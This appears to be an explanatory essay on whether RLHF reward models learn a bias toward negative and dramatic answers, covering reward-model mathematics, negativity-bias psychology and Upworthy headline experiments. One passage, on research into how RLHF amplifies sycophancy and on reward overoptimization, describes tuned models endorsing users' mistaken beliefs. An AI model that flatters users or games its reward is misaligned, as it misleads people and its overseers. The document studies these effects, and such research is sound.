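# Do reward models trained on human judgments inherit a taste for negativity and drama?

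## How a reward model learns from human choices, and why it might learn a bias

A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then gives any new answer a numerical score. Developers tune language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It lets developers train for qualities, such as tact or clarity, that nobody can write down as a rule, but it can also pass people's biases on to the chatbot. One suspected bias is a preference for the negative and the dramatic. Experiments with news headlines have found that negative wording draws clicks, and the people who judge chatbots' answers may be drawn to it too.

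Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to reheat rice. One answer explains that bacterial spores can survive cooking and multiply at room temperature, that the risk is small if the leftovers go into the fridge within an hour, and that the rice should be steaming hot before anyone eats it. Another answer opens with "leftover rice can poison you", dwells on bacteria that survive boiling and breed unseen on the kitchen counter, and ends with the same advice about refrigerating and reheating. Which would a rater, a person the developer pays to compare answers, choose?

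A rater might find the alarming answer more useful because it is harder to ignore, or might mark it down as overwrought. Both answers contain the same facts and the rater has to pick one, so the choice can reflect little except the wording.

### From choices to scores

Developers collect such choices by the thousand. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, comparing four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label showing which one a person chose. Four ranked answers give six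 pairs, and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

The label holds very little information. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the alternative on the screen. Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The label also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. A rater who picks the alarming answer about rice because it is vivid produces the same label as one who picks it because it seems thorough.

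The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, written r. To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the power r, this becomes

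P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of 2 points wins 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the accompanying course, stresses that the formula is an approximation that worked in early RLHF and stuck, not a law of nature.

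Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices. For each preference pair the computer works out a loss,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and shifts the scores in whichever direction lowers it. If the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 and little happens. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large.

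Since the loss depends only on how well the scores predict the winner, anything in the text that helps predict winners can raise a response's score. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, that score reflects helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and the influence of how the comparison was framed.

One might hope that quirks of this kind wash out over tens of thousands of labels. Some do, because errors that point in random directions cancel. A shared lean does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic for a different suspicion, namely that raters under psychological strain come to favor certain kinds of answer. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whose chance of picking such an answer has gone up by 15 percentage points, the whole dataset leans by 3 points, and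 further labels collected under the same conditions do not remove the lean. (They add that nobody has measured how large the effect is in real training data.)

A small lean is also hard to spot. If raters split 55 to 45 on pairs that differ only in alarm (wording that presents something as a threat), two raters would agree 50.5% of the time. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so a developer who monitors agreement between raters would see what looks like noise.

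### From scores to a tuned model

Once the reward model is trained, the developer has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this optimization makes the answers worse. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a larger reward model stood in for the raters' real judgment, and the smaller reward model's scores kept rising after the larger one's had begun to fall.

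Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The aim of tuning is then to maximize

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

where β sets the weight of the charge. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

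π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and the left-hand side is the ideal tuned model's probability for the same answer. The formula multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. A large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and lowering it concentrates more of the probability on the top-scoring answers. An answer with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability after tuning, whatever its score.

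Best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO) are other ways to use people's choices. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), this comes close to the KL-penalized optimum under certain assumptions. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims for the same optimum but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

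In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that one open-source training library uses a fixed β of 0.05, and that some 2026 recipes for training AI agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty altogether. This is partly because much of today's reinforcement learning relies on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which are harder to game than a reward model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how developers have replaced the three steps of 2022 with recipes that have many stages and, in several cases, merge many specialist models into one.

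However, no automatic check exists for the right tone in an answer about leftover rice, and developers collect preferences for judgments of this kind. Lambert notes that it is unknown how much of this judging people still do for the latest systems and how much AI models have taken over.

### A lean of five points, worked through

Suppose now that raters choose the alarming version of an answer 55% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the reward model predicts exactly that figure, so σ(gap) = 0.55, and the gap between the alarming and the calm score is

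r_alarming − r_calm = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

Even a reward difference of a fifth of a point can change the model's behavior substantially. Suppose the starting model gives alarming answers 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. Tuning multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold to about 1.85, so the tuned model gives alarming answers about 65% of the time. With β = 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, and about 93% of answers are alarming.

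If the raters instead choose the alarming version only 45% of the time, the gap becomes −0.20, the odds fall by the same factor, and at β = 0.1 the share drops from 20% to about 3%.

| Raters choose the alarming version | Reward gap | Alarming share after tuning, β = 0.1 | Alarming share after tuning, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 47% | −0.12 | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
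| 53% | 0.12 | 45% | 73% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% | 93% |

The 53% row corresponds to the 3-point lean in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, where a fifth of the labels were enough to produce it.

The KL penalty is too small at these settings to prevent this. Raising the share of alarming answers from 20% to 65% increases the average reward by about 0.09 and the penalty by only about 0.05. Past 65%, the penalty grows by more than the reward, so the ideal tuned model stops there.

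The 65% does not match the raters' own figure of 55% either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes the more general point that a KL-penalized model does not in general reproduce the proportions in which raters prefer things, because it keeps some of the starting model's tendencies. In the example, β = 0.1 gives 65% alarming answers, which is too high, and β = 1 would give 23%, which is far too low.

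The value of β also means little without the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Developers do rescale rewards, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the KL penalty on language models, which normalized the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a step like that halved the gap in the example, the share at β = 0.1 would be about 41% instead of 65%. The percentages indicate how sensitive the outcome is, but they don't forecast the behavior of any particular chatbot.

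The calculation assumes that calm and alarming answers would otherwise receive the same reward. Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and much else, and these differences could easily change the reward by more than 0.20. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approximates.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but its mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Under gentle tuning, a trait spreads if, among the answers the starting model would write, those with the trait score higher on average than those without it. Under strong tuning, the top-scoring answers dominate, which can reverse the result.

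This could well matter for drama. Suppose raters prefer most alarming answers to calm ones 55% of the time, but reject one in ten, the hysterical ones, 90% of the time. The alarming answers then score slightly lower on average than the calm ones, and gentle tuning makes them a little rarer. Stronger tuning, at β = 0.1, nearly eliminates the hysterical answers but makes the other alarming ones more common, so the alarming share of all answers rises from 20% to about 63%.

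Shapira and colleagues also checked the prediction on actual reward models. For each prompt that contained a user's mistake, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The sign of the gap in average scores therefore predicted whether sycophancy increased or decreased, but they did not test alarm.

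The direction of a small skew therefore matters greatly. A skew is a systematic lean toward or away from a feature when the answers are otherwise equally good. If we know only that raters are roughly indifferent to alarm, choosing the more alarming answer between 45% and 55% of the time, we can't tell whether tuning will make alarm rare or the norm.

### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that reward models inherit a taste for negativity and drama can now take the form of an argument:

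1. People favor negative and dramatic content.
2. That favor shows in the labels that developers use for training.
3. Reward models learn it from the labels.
4. Tuning enlarges it.

If all of this is true, tuned models will write more negatively and dramatically than the models they started from, even where the facts do not justify it.

Most of what researchers know about people's appetite for bad news comes from attention signals, which are records of what people did with content, such as clicks, shares and watch time. The labels in a preference dataset usually record rater approval, which is a person's stated judgment that one answer is better than another. Someone may click on a lurid headline but call it a poor one if asked. Evidence that bad news attracts attention therefore doesn't by itself show that preference labels favor it, except where a developer trains on clicks or similar records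 directly.

Even if the labels are biased toward alarming answers, a reward model might not learn the bias. The dataset may contain few pairs in which one answer is more alarming than the other, or alarming answers may tend to have something else that raters dislike, such as exaggeration. Researchers can examine this without tuning any language model by giving a reward model texts to score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using every possible one-token answer to a question.

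The arithmetic supports the fourth premise, but it applies equally to a preference in the opposite direction. If raters like alarm slightly less than calm, the same four steps lead to chatbots that are blander and more soothing than the models they started from. The argument may also hold for negativity but not for drama, or the reverse, since either can occur without the other. A plain statement that a treatment does not work, for example, is negative but not dramatic.

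## What counts as negativity, alarm and drama

People can react strongly to something without wanting more of it. A diner who finds a cockroach in the soup will remember it longer than the soup, but won't want to find another. Much of the psychology behind the suspicion that reward models inherit a taste for negativity concerns reactions like this one. It shows that bad things affect people more than good things do, but that doesn't mean people prefer answers full of bad things.

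### Negativity bias

Psychologists use the term "negativity bias" for the tendency of negative things to affect people more than equally strong positive things. Two research teams independently reviewed the evidence in 2001. One of the reviews, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues), covered studies of marriage, health, learning and first impressions, and concluded that bad events have larger and longer-lasting effects than good events of the same kind. In one series of experiments, between 77% and 88% of people who were about to hear both good and bad news asked for the bad news first.

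Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), divide negativity bias into four components. The simplest is potency, as when losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. The best evidence comes from studies of possessions, in which people randomly given an object often want about twice as much money to part with it as other people would pay to get it. Rozin and Royzman acknowledge that the effect didn't show up reliably in their own unpublished data on plain wins and losses of money.

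Negative feelings also have steeper gradients, meaning they grow faster than positive ones as an event approaches. Someone with a dental appointment and a dinner with friends on the same day may look forward to that day a month ahead and dread it the night before. When Rozin and Royzman asked people to rate a good and a bad event due on the same day, the ratings were more negative if that day was tomorrow than if it was a month away.

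Dominance means that people judge a mixture of good and bad as worse than the sum of its parts. A slightly rancid taste, for example, ruins an otherwise good soup. Rozin and Royzman define dominance so that it is distinct from potency. Suppose that losing $100 is exactly as bad for someone as winning $150 is good. The two together should cancel out, but under dominance the person still feels worse off. In an extreme example from moral judgment, a few hundred psychology students said how many lives a murderer would have to save, risking his or her own each time, to be forgiven for one killing. The median answer was 25.

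The remaining component, differentiation, means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Rozin and Royzman list 31 words that describe pain, such as "throbbing" and "gnawing", and only 14 that describe pleasure.

Rozin and Royzman cite evidence that people treat nearly neutral things as slightly positive, and that bad outweighs good only when both are strong. A mildly worrying phrase in an answer about leftover rice may therefore have no special effect on a rater. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* (2026) says that people also differ considerably in how much negativity bias they show, and mentions some evidence that people lean toward the positive in late adulthood.

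The main objection to a general negativity bias is that people mostly talk about good things. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood reported that speakers of 13 languages used positive words more often than negative ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, and larger studies have since supported it. *Positivity of the English Language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2012) found that people's ratings of more than 10,000 of the most common English words lean clearly positive. *The Role of Emotional Valence* (2019) reviews experiments in which adults also recognized positive words faster than negative ones.

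Baumeister and colleagues reply that good things prevail because there are more of them, even though each bad thing has more effect. In one experiment they describe, people talked about themselves on video and used far more positive than negative emotion words, but it was the negative words that swayed viewers' impressions. One of the review's authors later told the British Psychological Society, in *‘Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things’*, that bad things have more effect when all else is equal and that no genuine exception had turned up since 2001.

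This answer seems fair but incomplete. How often people use positive words is a different quantity from how much a negative word affects them, and we can't tell from either which of two texts a person would choose. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, treat the two traditions as rival predictions about headlines that only an experiment could decide between. In the video experiment, viewers found speakers who used more negative emotion words less warm and less competent, which is a reason to doubt that raters would favor negative wording.

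### What editors select

The rest of the vocabulary comes from journalism. A news value is a property, such as conflict or surprise, that makes editors more likely to run a story. The classic list is in Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They compared the world to many radio stations broadcasting at once and asked which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial. This gave them twelve factors, including unexpectedness and negative consequences. Conflict isn't on the list, but it arises from combinations of factors, since negative news about powerful nations or people is often about a conflict between them.

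Galtung and Ruge give four reasons why bad news gets into the paper, none of which requires anyone to enjoy it. Bad events can happen quickly enough to fit between two issues of a daily newspaper, as when a house that took months to build burns down in an hour. People agree more readily that a fire is bad than that a new motorway is good. Bad events also tend to be rarer and less predictable. The fourth reason, that bad news matches what readers already expect, is the only one about the audience's state of mind, and they make it depend on a high level of general anxiety.

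They based the list on common-sense reasoning about perception, without watching journalists at work, and tested some of its implications on how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Harcup and O'Neill later checked the list against a wider range of stories. For *What Is News?* (2001), they examined lead stories in three British newspapers and proposed ten values of their own. For a 2016 update with the same main title, they read 711 lead stories from ten British papers and expanded their list to fifteen.

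| | Galtung and Ruge, 1965 | Harcup and O'Neill, 2001 | Harcup and O'Neill, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | Negative consequences | Bad news | Bad news, such as death, injury or defeat |
| Conflict | No separate factor | Part of bad news | Conflict, such as arguments, strikes or wars |
| Surprise | Unexpectedness | Surprise | Surprise |
| Drama | No separate factor | Part of entertainment | Drama, such as sieges, rescues or court cases |

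Drama has its own row because it can end happily. A rescue at sea is dramatic, and it is good news.

Of the 711 stories, 442 (62%) contained bad news, 345 (49%) an element of surprise and 137 (19%) good news, with some stories counted more than once. These figures describe what editors put at the top of a page. They do not show that readers approved, or even that editors favored bad events over good ones, since nobody knows what share of the day's events was bad. Drawing on earlier research, Harcup and O'Neill say that news values may reflect newsroom habits and commercial pressure more than what citizens want or need. In *Preface*, an introduction to a later book on the media, Galtung described the twelve factors as distortions worth knowing about.

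A less famous part of the 1965 theory may matter more for chatbots. Galtung and Ruge expected that once journalists had picked a story, they would also play up whatever made it newsworthy, and that everyone who handled the story after them would do the same. With a chatbot, the user usually picks the topic, such as leftover rice, but how much the answer plays up the danger depends on the chatbot.

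### Valence, arousal, alarm and drama

Valence is how positive or negative a text is. Arousal is how strongly it excites or agitates the reader, whether pleasantly or not. "The library has closed for good" is negative but fairly low in arousal, while "We won!" is positive and high in arousal.

Negativity and intensity both seem to matter for attention. In *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain*, people sorted pictures as positive, negative or neutral while researchers recorded their brain activity. Positive and negative pictures each produced a larger response than neutral ones, and negative pictures produced a larger response than positive ones that were just as extreme and arousing. So comparing furious text with calm text doesn't show whether people responded to the negativity or the intensity.

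Alarm and drama describe how a text presents its subject. Alarm is wording that presents something as a threat. It is warranted if the facts support that degree of threat, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Drama is emphasis on conflict, blame, high stakes or strong emotion.

A text can cause unwarranted alarm even if every sentence in it is true. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) gives an example from psychology textbooks. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people judged the length of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. About 75% of them went along with the group at least once, which writers often cite as evidence that independent judgment is fragile. But across all the trials in which the group was wrong, people gave an independent answer about 68% of the time. Someone who reads only the first figure will probably come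 away more worried about human nature than the experiment justifies.

People can also add negativity without meaning to. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’* (2025), an article on storytelling in science communication, describes an experiment in which people passed stories along a chain. As they retold the stories, they turned events that could have been either good or bad into bad ones.

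An answer can be negative and alarming and still be appropriate. If a user describes a mole that has changed shape and started to bleed, the answer should mention skin cancer and urge the user to see a doctor soon. A soothing answer would be worse, and might be dangerous. The same warning would be unwarranted for a freckle that has looked the same for twenty years. Because the wording is identical, a method that uses only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

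A report of a massacre has about as negative a subject as a text can have, but its wording may be flat, giving the date, the place and the number of dead. Software that rates valence by counting negative words would score it as far more negative than a breathless article about a celebrity's divorce, even though the article is much more dramatic. The report may deeply upset readers because of the events it describes, and gentler words would only make it less accurate.

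An ecstatic review of a vacuum cleaner is the reverse. It is positive, highly arousing and not alarming, but it counts as drama because it emphasizes strong emotion. That emotion is out of place if the user wanted a sober comparison of two vacuum cleaners. A reward model that scores gushing prose higher therefore favors drama without favoring negativity, and a researcher who measures only negative words will miss this bias.

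Whether a piece of fiction is too negative or dramatic depends more on the request than on the facts. A user who asks for a tragedy wants conflict, high stakes and grief, so a version in which everyone reconciles early is a failure. Rozin and Royzman mention tragic drama and horror films among the things that people gradually learn to like despite an initial aversion. A rater who picks the more harrowing of two tragedies is doing the job properly. But it is a problem if the reward model learns from such choices that harrowing text is better in general and scores it higher in answers to factual questions.

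The last case is blunt criticism. A user plans to open a café, and the answer points out that the rent alone exceeds the projected sales, so the money will run out within four months. If the arithmetic is right, this bad news is the most useful part of the answer. Customers seem to value negative information for similar reasons. According to *Impact of online negative and positive reviews on app innovation* (2025), people often find negative product reviews more helpful than positive ones, partly because negative reviews help them avoid risks. Calling the plan "a catastrophe in the making" or the user "reckless" would add drama and blame but no information about the rent.

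### Negative content and negative judging

People use "negativity bias" to mean two things that a study of raters has to distinguish. One is a taste for negative content, where a rater prefers an answer because it dwells on what is bad or threatening. The other is a habit of weighing an answer's flaws more heavily than its merits. A rater may have this habit without any taste for negative content.

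Most of the evidence on how people judge one another concerns the habit of giving more weight to the bad than to the good. Baumeister and colleagues describe a study of job interviewers in which it took an average of 3.8 unfavorable pieces of information to reverse an initial decision to hire, but 8.8 favorable ones to reverse an initial rejection. *Asymmetric morality* predicts that people blame bad behavior more than they praise equally extreme good behavior.

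A rater with this habit might compare two answers about removing a wine stain. The first has three useful points and one small mistake, and the second has one useful point and no mistakes. If merits and mistakes count equally, the first answer wins by 2 points to 1. If a mistake counts 2.3 times as much as a merit, which is the ratio of 8.8 to 3.8, the first answer drops to 0.7 points and loses. The ratio is only an illustration, since it comes from interviewers changing their minds about people, not from raters adding up points in a text.

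A reward model that learned from many such choices would favor answers with nothing wrong in them. The easiest way to write such an answer is to say little and qualify it heavily, which would make the answers bland. Negative judging could even make chatbots less alarming, because a rater who sees exaggeration as a flaw would mark it down sharply. So the psychological principle that seems to support the suspicion about reward models can also predict the opposite.

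Raters may not judge answers this way. Rozin and Royzman report a study in which the bias disappeared when people compared a wholly good person with a wholly bad one, so it may arise only when people judge a mixture of good and bad. Most chatbot answers are mixtures, so the bias could apply to them. But when people judge ability, good evidence often outweighs bad. Someone who acts brilliantly once and stupidly three times still seems intelligent, because a stupid person could not have managed the brilliant act. A rater who treats an answer as a display of skill might likewise forgive a mistake if the answer also contains an excellent insight.

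Baumeister and colleagues cite another study in which people formed an overall impression of a person with one good trait and one bad one, such as someone honest but stupid. The bad trait outweighed the good one whether it concerned morals or ability. Choosing the better of two answers is also an overall judgment, so raters probably give flaws more weight than strengths, although in all these experiments people judged other people rather than text.

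### A definition of the fault

A reward model has the fault at issue if it gives a higher score for alarm or drama that neither the facts nor the request calls for. To check for it, one needs two answers to the same prompt with the same facts and the same advice. The calm answer must already convey as much danger as the facts support, in the tone that the user asked for. The other answer adds alarm or drama. The fault is then a tendency, across many such pairs, for

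r(answer with added alarm or drama) > r(calm answer)

where r is the reward model's score, as before. One pair proves little, because a reward model may prefer one answer for some accidental reason such as its length.

This definition does not include the word "negative", so a reward model is working correctly when it scores the warning about the bleeding mole above a reassuring answer, or scores the honest verdict on the café higher. The opening "leftover rice can poison you" is literally true, but it makes a small, manageable risk look like a large one. Reward models have the fault if they regularly score answers of this kind higher.

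Someone still has to decide how much alarm the facts support, and reasonable people will disagree about a one-in-a-thousand risk. They will disagree less about clear cases, so a test can start with those. It should also include cases where alarm is warranted, like the mole. If every case were like the leftover rice, where alarm is unwarranted, a reward model could pass by giving every frightening answer a low score.

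## Whether people choose negative content: headline and sharing experiments

News sites often test several headlines for the same story by showing each visitor one at random and counting clicks. Because the story stays the same, these tests are the closest equivalent in journalism to comparing pairs of answers that differ only in tone. Clicks measure attention rather than rater approval, but if people have a taste for negative wording, it should show up in these tests.

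### The Upworthy headline tests

Much of the research uses tests from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 that pioneered clickbait, headlines that tease readers into clicking. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained the records of 22,743 tests, with about 105,000 headline variants and 5.7 million clicks. Many of these tests varied only the picture. The researchers removed tests with a single headline and merged duplicates, and their estimates come from the remaining 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, with about 2.8 million clicks. They registered their predictions before receiving the data, so they could not have chosen a hypothesis to fit it.

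To measure negativity, they used a dictionary of 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and 620 positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". A positive word that closely followed a "not" counted as negative. They then fitted a model of roughly this form:

log-odds of a click = story's baseline + b₁ × share of positive words + b₂ × share of negative words + adjustments

The baseline accounts for some stories attracting more clicks than others, whatever their headlines say. The analysis also adjusts for the headline's length, its reading difficulty and how long Upworthy had been running.

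In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Both effects kept the same direction when the researchers let them vary from story to story and when they used two other word lists. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers had not come looking for negative stories.

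The 2.3% is a relative change in the click rate, not a change in percentage points. At the median click rate in the data, 1.07%, one more negative word raises clicks per 10,000 views from 107 to about 109.5. At the mean rate of 1.39%, the gain is about 3.2 clicks.

An editor could not have noticed an effect of this size in a single test. The headlines in the analysis received about 52 clicks each on average, so a negative word added roughly one click, while chance alone would often move the count by seven in either direction. Other differences between headlines can matter much more. In a test for a story about a girl and some cartoons, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while one with the words "Incredibly Troubling" had a rate of 0.66%, even though both contain a negative word. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but it is about 30 times the average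 effect of a negative word.

The headlines in a test also differed in more than tone. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and having their boss try to silence them had a click rate of 0.92%, while one that asked them to give 12 minutes to support the troops had a rate of 0.21%. Only the more negative headline made clear what the story was about, so readers may have clicked because it was more informative. Averaging over thousands of tests does not remove this problem if negative headlines generally reveal more of the story.

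### Fear, sadness and anger

Fear words are closer to alarm than negative words in general. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear, anger and sadness would attract clicks and that words associated with joy would discourage them. The predictions held for sadness and joy. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between headlines) in the sadness score raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, and the same increase in the joy score lowered them by 0.9%.

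Contrary to the prediction, fear lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. The estimate for anger was close to zero but not precise enough to rule out a small effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, which is a public act, than when they decide what to read.

The result for fear is some evidence against the suspicion about reward models, since raters seem unlikely to reward fearful wording if it repels readers even on a clickbait site. But the evidence is limited because the analysis compared headlines whose emotional words leaned toward fear with headlines whose emotional words leaned toward something else, such as trust or surprise, rather than with calm headlines. The researchers scored each headline by how its emotional words divided among eight emotions, so that the eight shares added up to 100%. A headline with one fearful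 word and no other emotional words scored 100% for fear, and so did a headline with four fearful words and no others. The researchers left out headlines with no emotional words because they could not compute the shares.

The scores also matched human judgment only loosely. When eight people rated a sample of headlines for fear, the correlation between their average rating and the word-based score was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found more clicks on headlines that combined emotions into outrage or disapproval. But words about morality reduced clicks, and negative words increased clicks less in headlines that contained moral words.

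The language that attracts clicks may not keep people reading. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) describes a study of more than 600,000 reading sessions on 35,000 pieces of content, along with controlled experiments. Anxious, exciting and hopeful language encouraged people to keep reading, while sad language discouraged them. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for clicks. The researchers attribute these effects to how much arousal and uncertainty each emotion evokes. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has already decided to read the answer, so the finding about continued reading may be more relevant to chatbots than the finding about clicks.

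### A replication and a fault in the data

Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. Among the words the dictionary counted as positive, the second most common in the Upworthy headlines was "pretty", which is not positive in "pretty awful". Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, therefore had two large language models judge the headlines by their meaning. They first reproduced the original results, both with the original code and from the published description alone. With the new measure, negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer.

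In their *Response to Replication Report of "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (2025), Robertson and colleagues called their main claim "highly robust" and said the replication had made them much more confident in it. Their confidence seems justified for the negativity finding, which held after a change in the factor most likely to have distorted it, but the claim that positive words drive readers away is now doubtful.

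A more serious problem is that 7,004 of Upworthy's tests, 22% of the total, probably did not assign headlines to visitors at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues, who assembled the archive of the tests, reported this in a 2024 correction to their original description of it. The affected tests ran between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. Upworthy's software picked a headline at random for each visitor, but a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic, apparently sent everyone the same copy for a while before switching to another. One headline might therefore have run in the morning and another in the evening, to different visitors. Matias and colleagues advise researchers who study cause and effect to leave out every test from this period. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) now includes a column marking the affected tests.

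Robertson and colleagues' data run from January 2013 to April 2015, which includes the whole faulty period. Nobody appears to have published a recalculation of the 2.3% without that period, and neither the replication nor the reply settles whether the figure would change.

There are reasons to expect the effect to survive. The fault could create a false preference for negative headlines only if the cache served them when visitors were readier to click, and nothing suggests that it did. Random differences in timing would mostly add noise, though they would also make the estimate look more precise than it is. By a rough calculation, if the faulty tests carry 22% of the weight in the estimate, they would need to show an effect of more than 10% per negative word to produce the whole result by themselves. They may carry more weight, since Gligorić and colleagues report that Upworthy had 80 million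 visitors in November 2013 alone. But even at half the weight, they would need to show an effect of 4.6% per negative word, twice the published figure.

### Other analyses of the same tests

Gligorić and colleagues analyzed the archive much as one would train a reward model. They formed 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same story with the same picture, and recorded only which headline had the higher click rate. They then fitted a model in which the chance that one headline beats another is σ(difference in score), the same formula used to learn rewards from raters' choices. In their model, each headline's score depends on simple features, such as whether it contains a negative-emotion word or the word "I".

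A negative-emotion word raised a headline's score by 0.18 points. Of two otherwise similar headlines, the one with such a word wins about 54.5% of the time, which is σ(0.18). This agrees well with Robertson and colleagues' figure, because with 52 clicks per headline, a headline with a 2.3% advantage should win about 55% of comparisons. Positive-emotion words had no reliable effect, as in the later replication.

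The 54.5% preference is close to the 55% in the worked example about alarming answers. If a developer trained a reward model on these pairs and tuned a language model with β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.18 would raise the share of texts with a negative-emotion word from 20% to about 60%, all else being equal. An effect that adds about one click to a headline's 52 could therefore substantially change a model trained on clicks. Researchers have tested this possibility on Upworthy's own headlines. The effect would carry over to a model trained on rater approval only if raters share the preference.

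Some pronouns were more useful than negative words, though. Words such as "I" and "my" were worth 0.24 points, and words such as "she" and "his" were worth 0.22. With all the features together, the model picked the winning headline only 54% of the time, and 58% of the time among the pairs with the largest differences in click rate. Fitting the model to more than four times as many pairs did not make it much more accurate, so these features miss most of what makes a headline win.

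Writers often guess wrong about which wording will work. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) used thousands of Upworthy experiments to test textual features that earlier research or industry advice had recommended, after checking the measures of those features with human judges. The features did affect clicks, but not always in the expected direction. This is a good reason not to infer what readers want from general psychology, including negativity bias. The paper also cites a June 2024 post about the randomization fault by Dean Eckles, one of the two people who had alerted the archive's creators to it, so its estimates may already allow for the fault.

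The target of the negativity seems to matter more than the negativity itself. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examines headlines that mention social groups. Headlines with both negative language and group identity language had a 9.9% higher click rate, close to the sum of the separate effects. Negativity about groups the reader does not belong to increased clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group.

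| Wording of the headline | Study | Clicks per 10,000 views, if the comparison headline gets 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One more positive word | Robertson and colleagues | 99 |
| One more negative word | Robertson and colleagues | 102 |
| Negative language only | Rasmussen and colleagues | 104 |
| Identity language only | Rasmussen and colleagues | 106 |
| Negative and identity language | Rasmussen and colleagues | 110 |
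| Negativity about the reader's own group | Rasmussen and colleagues | 102 |
| Negativity about an out-group | Rasmussen and colleagues | 114 |

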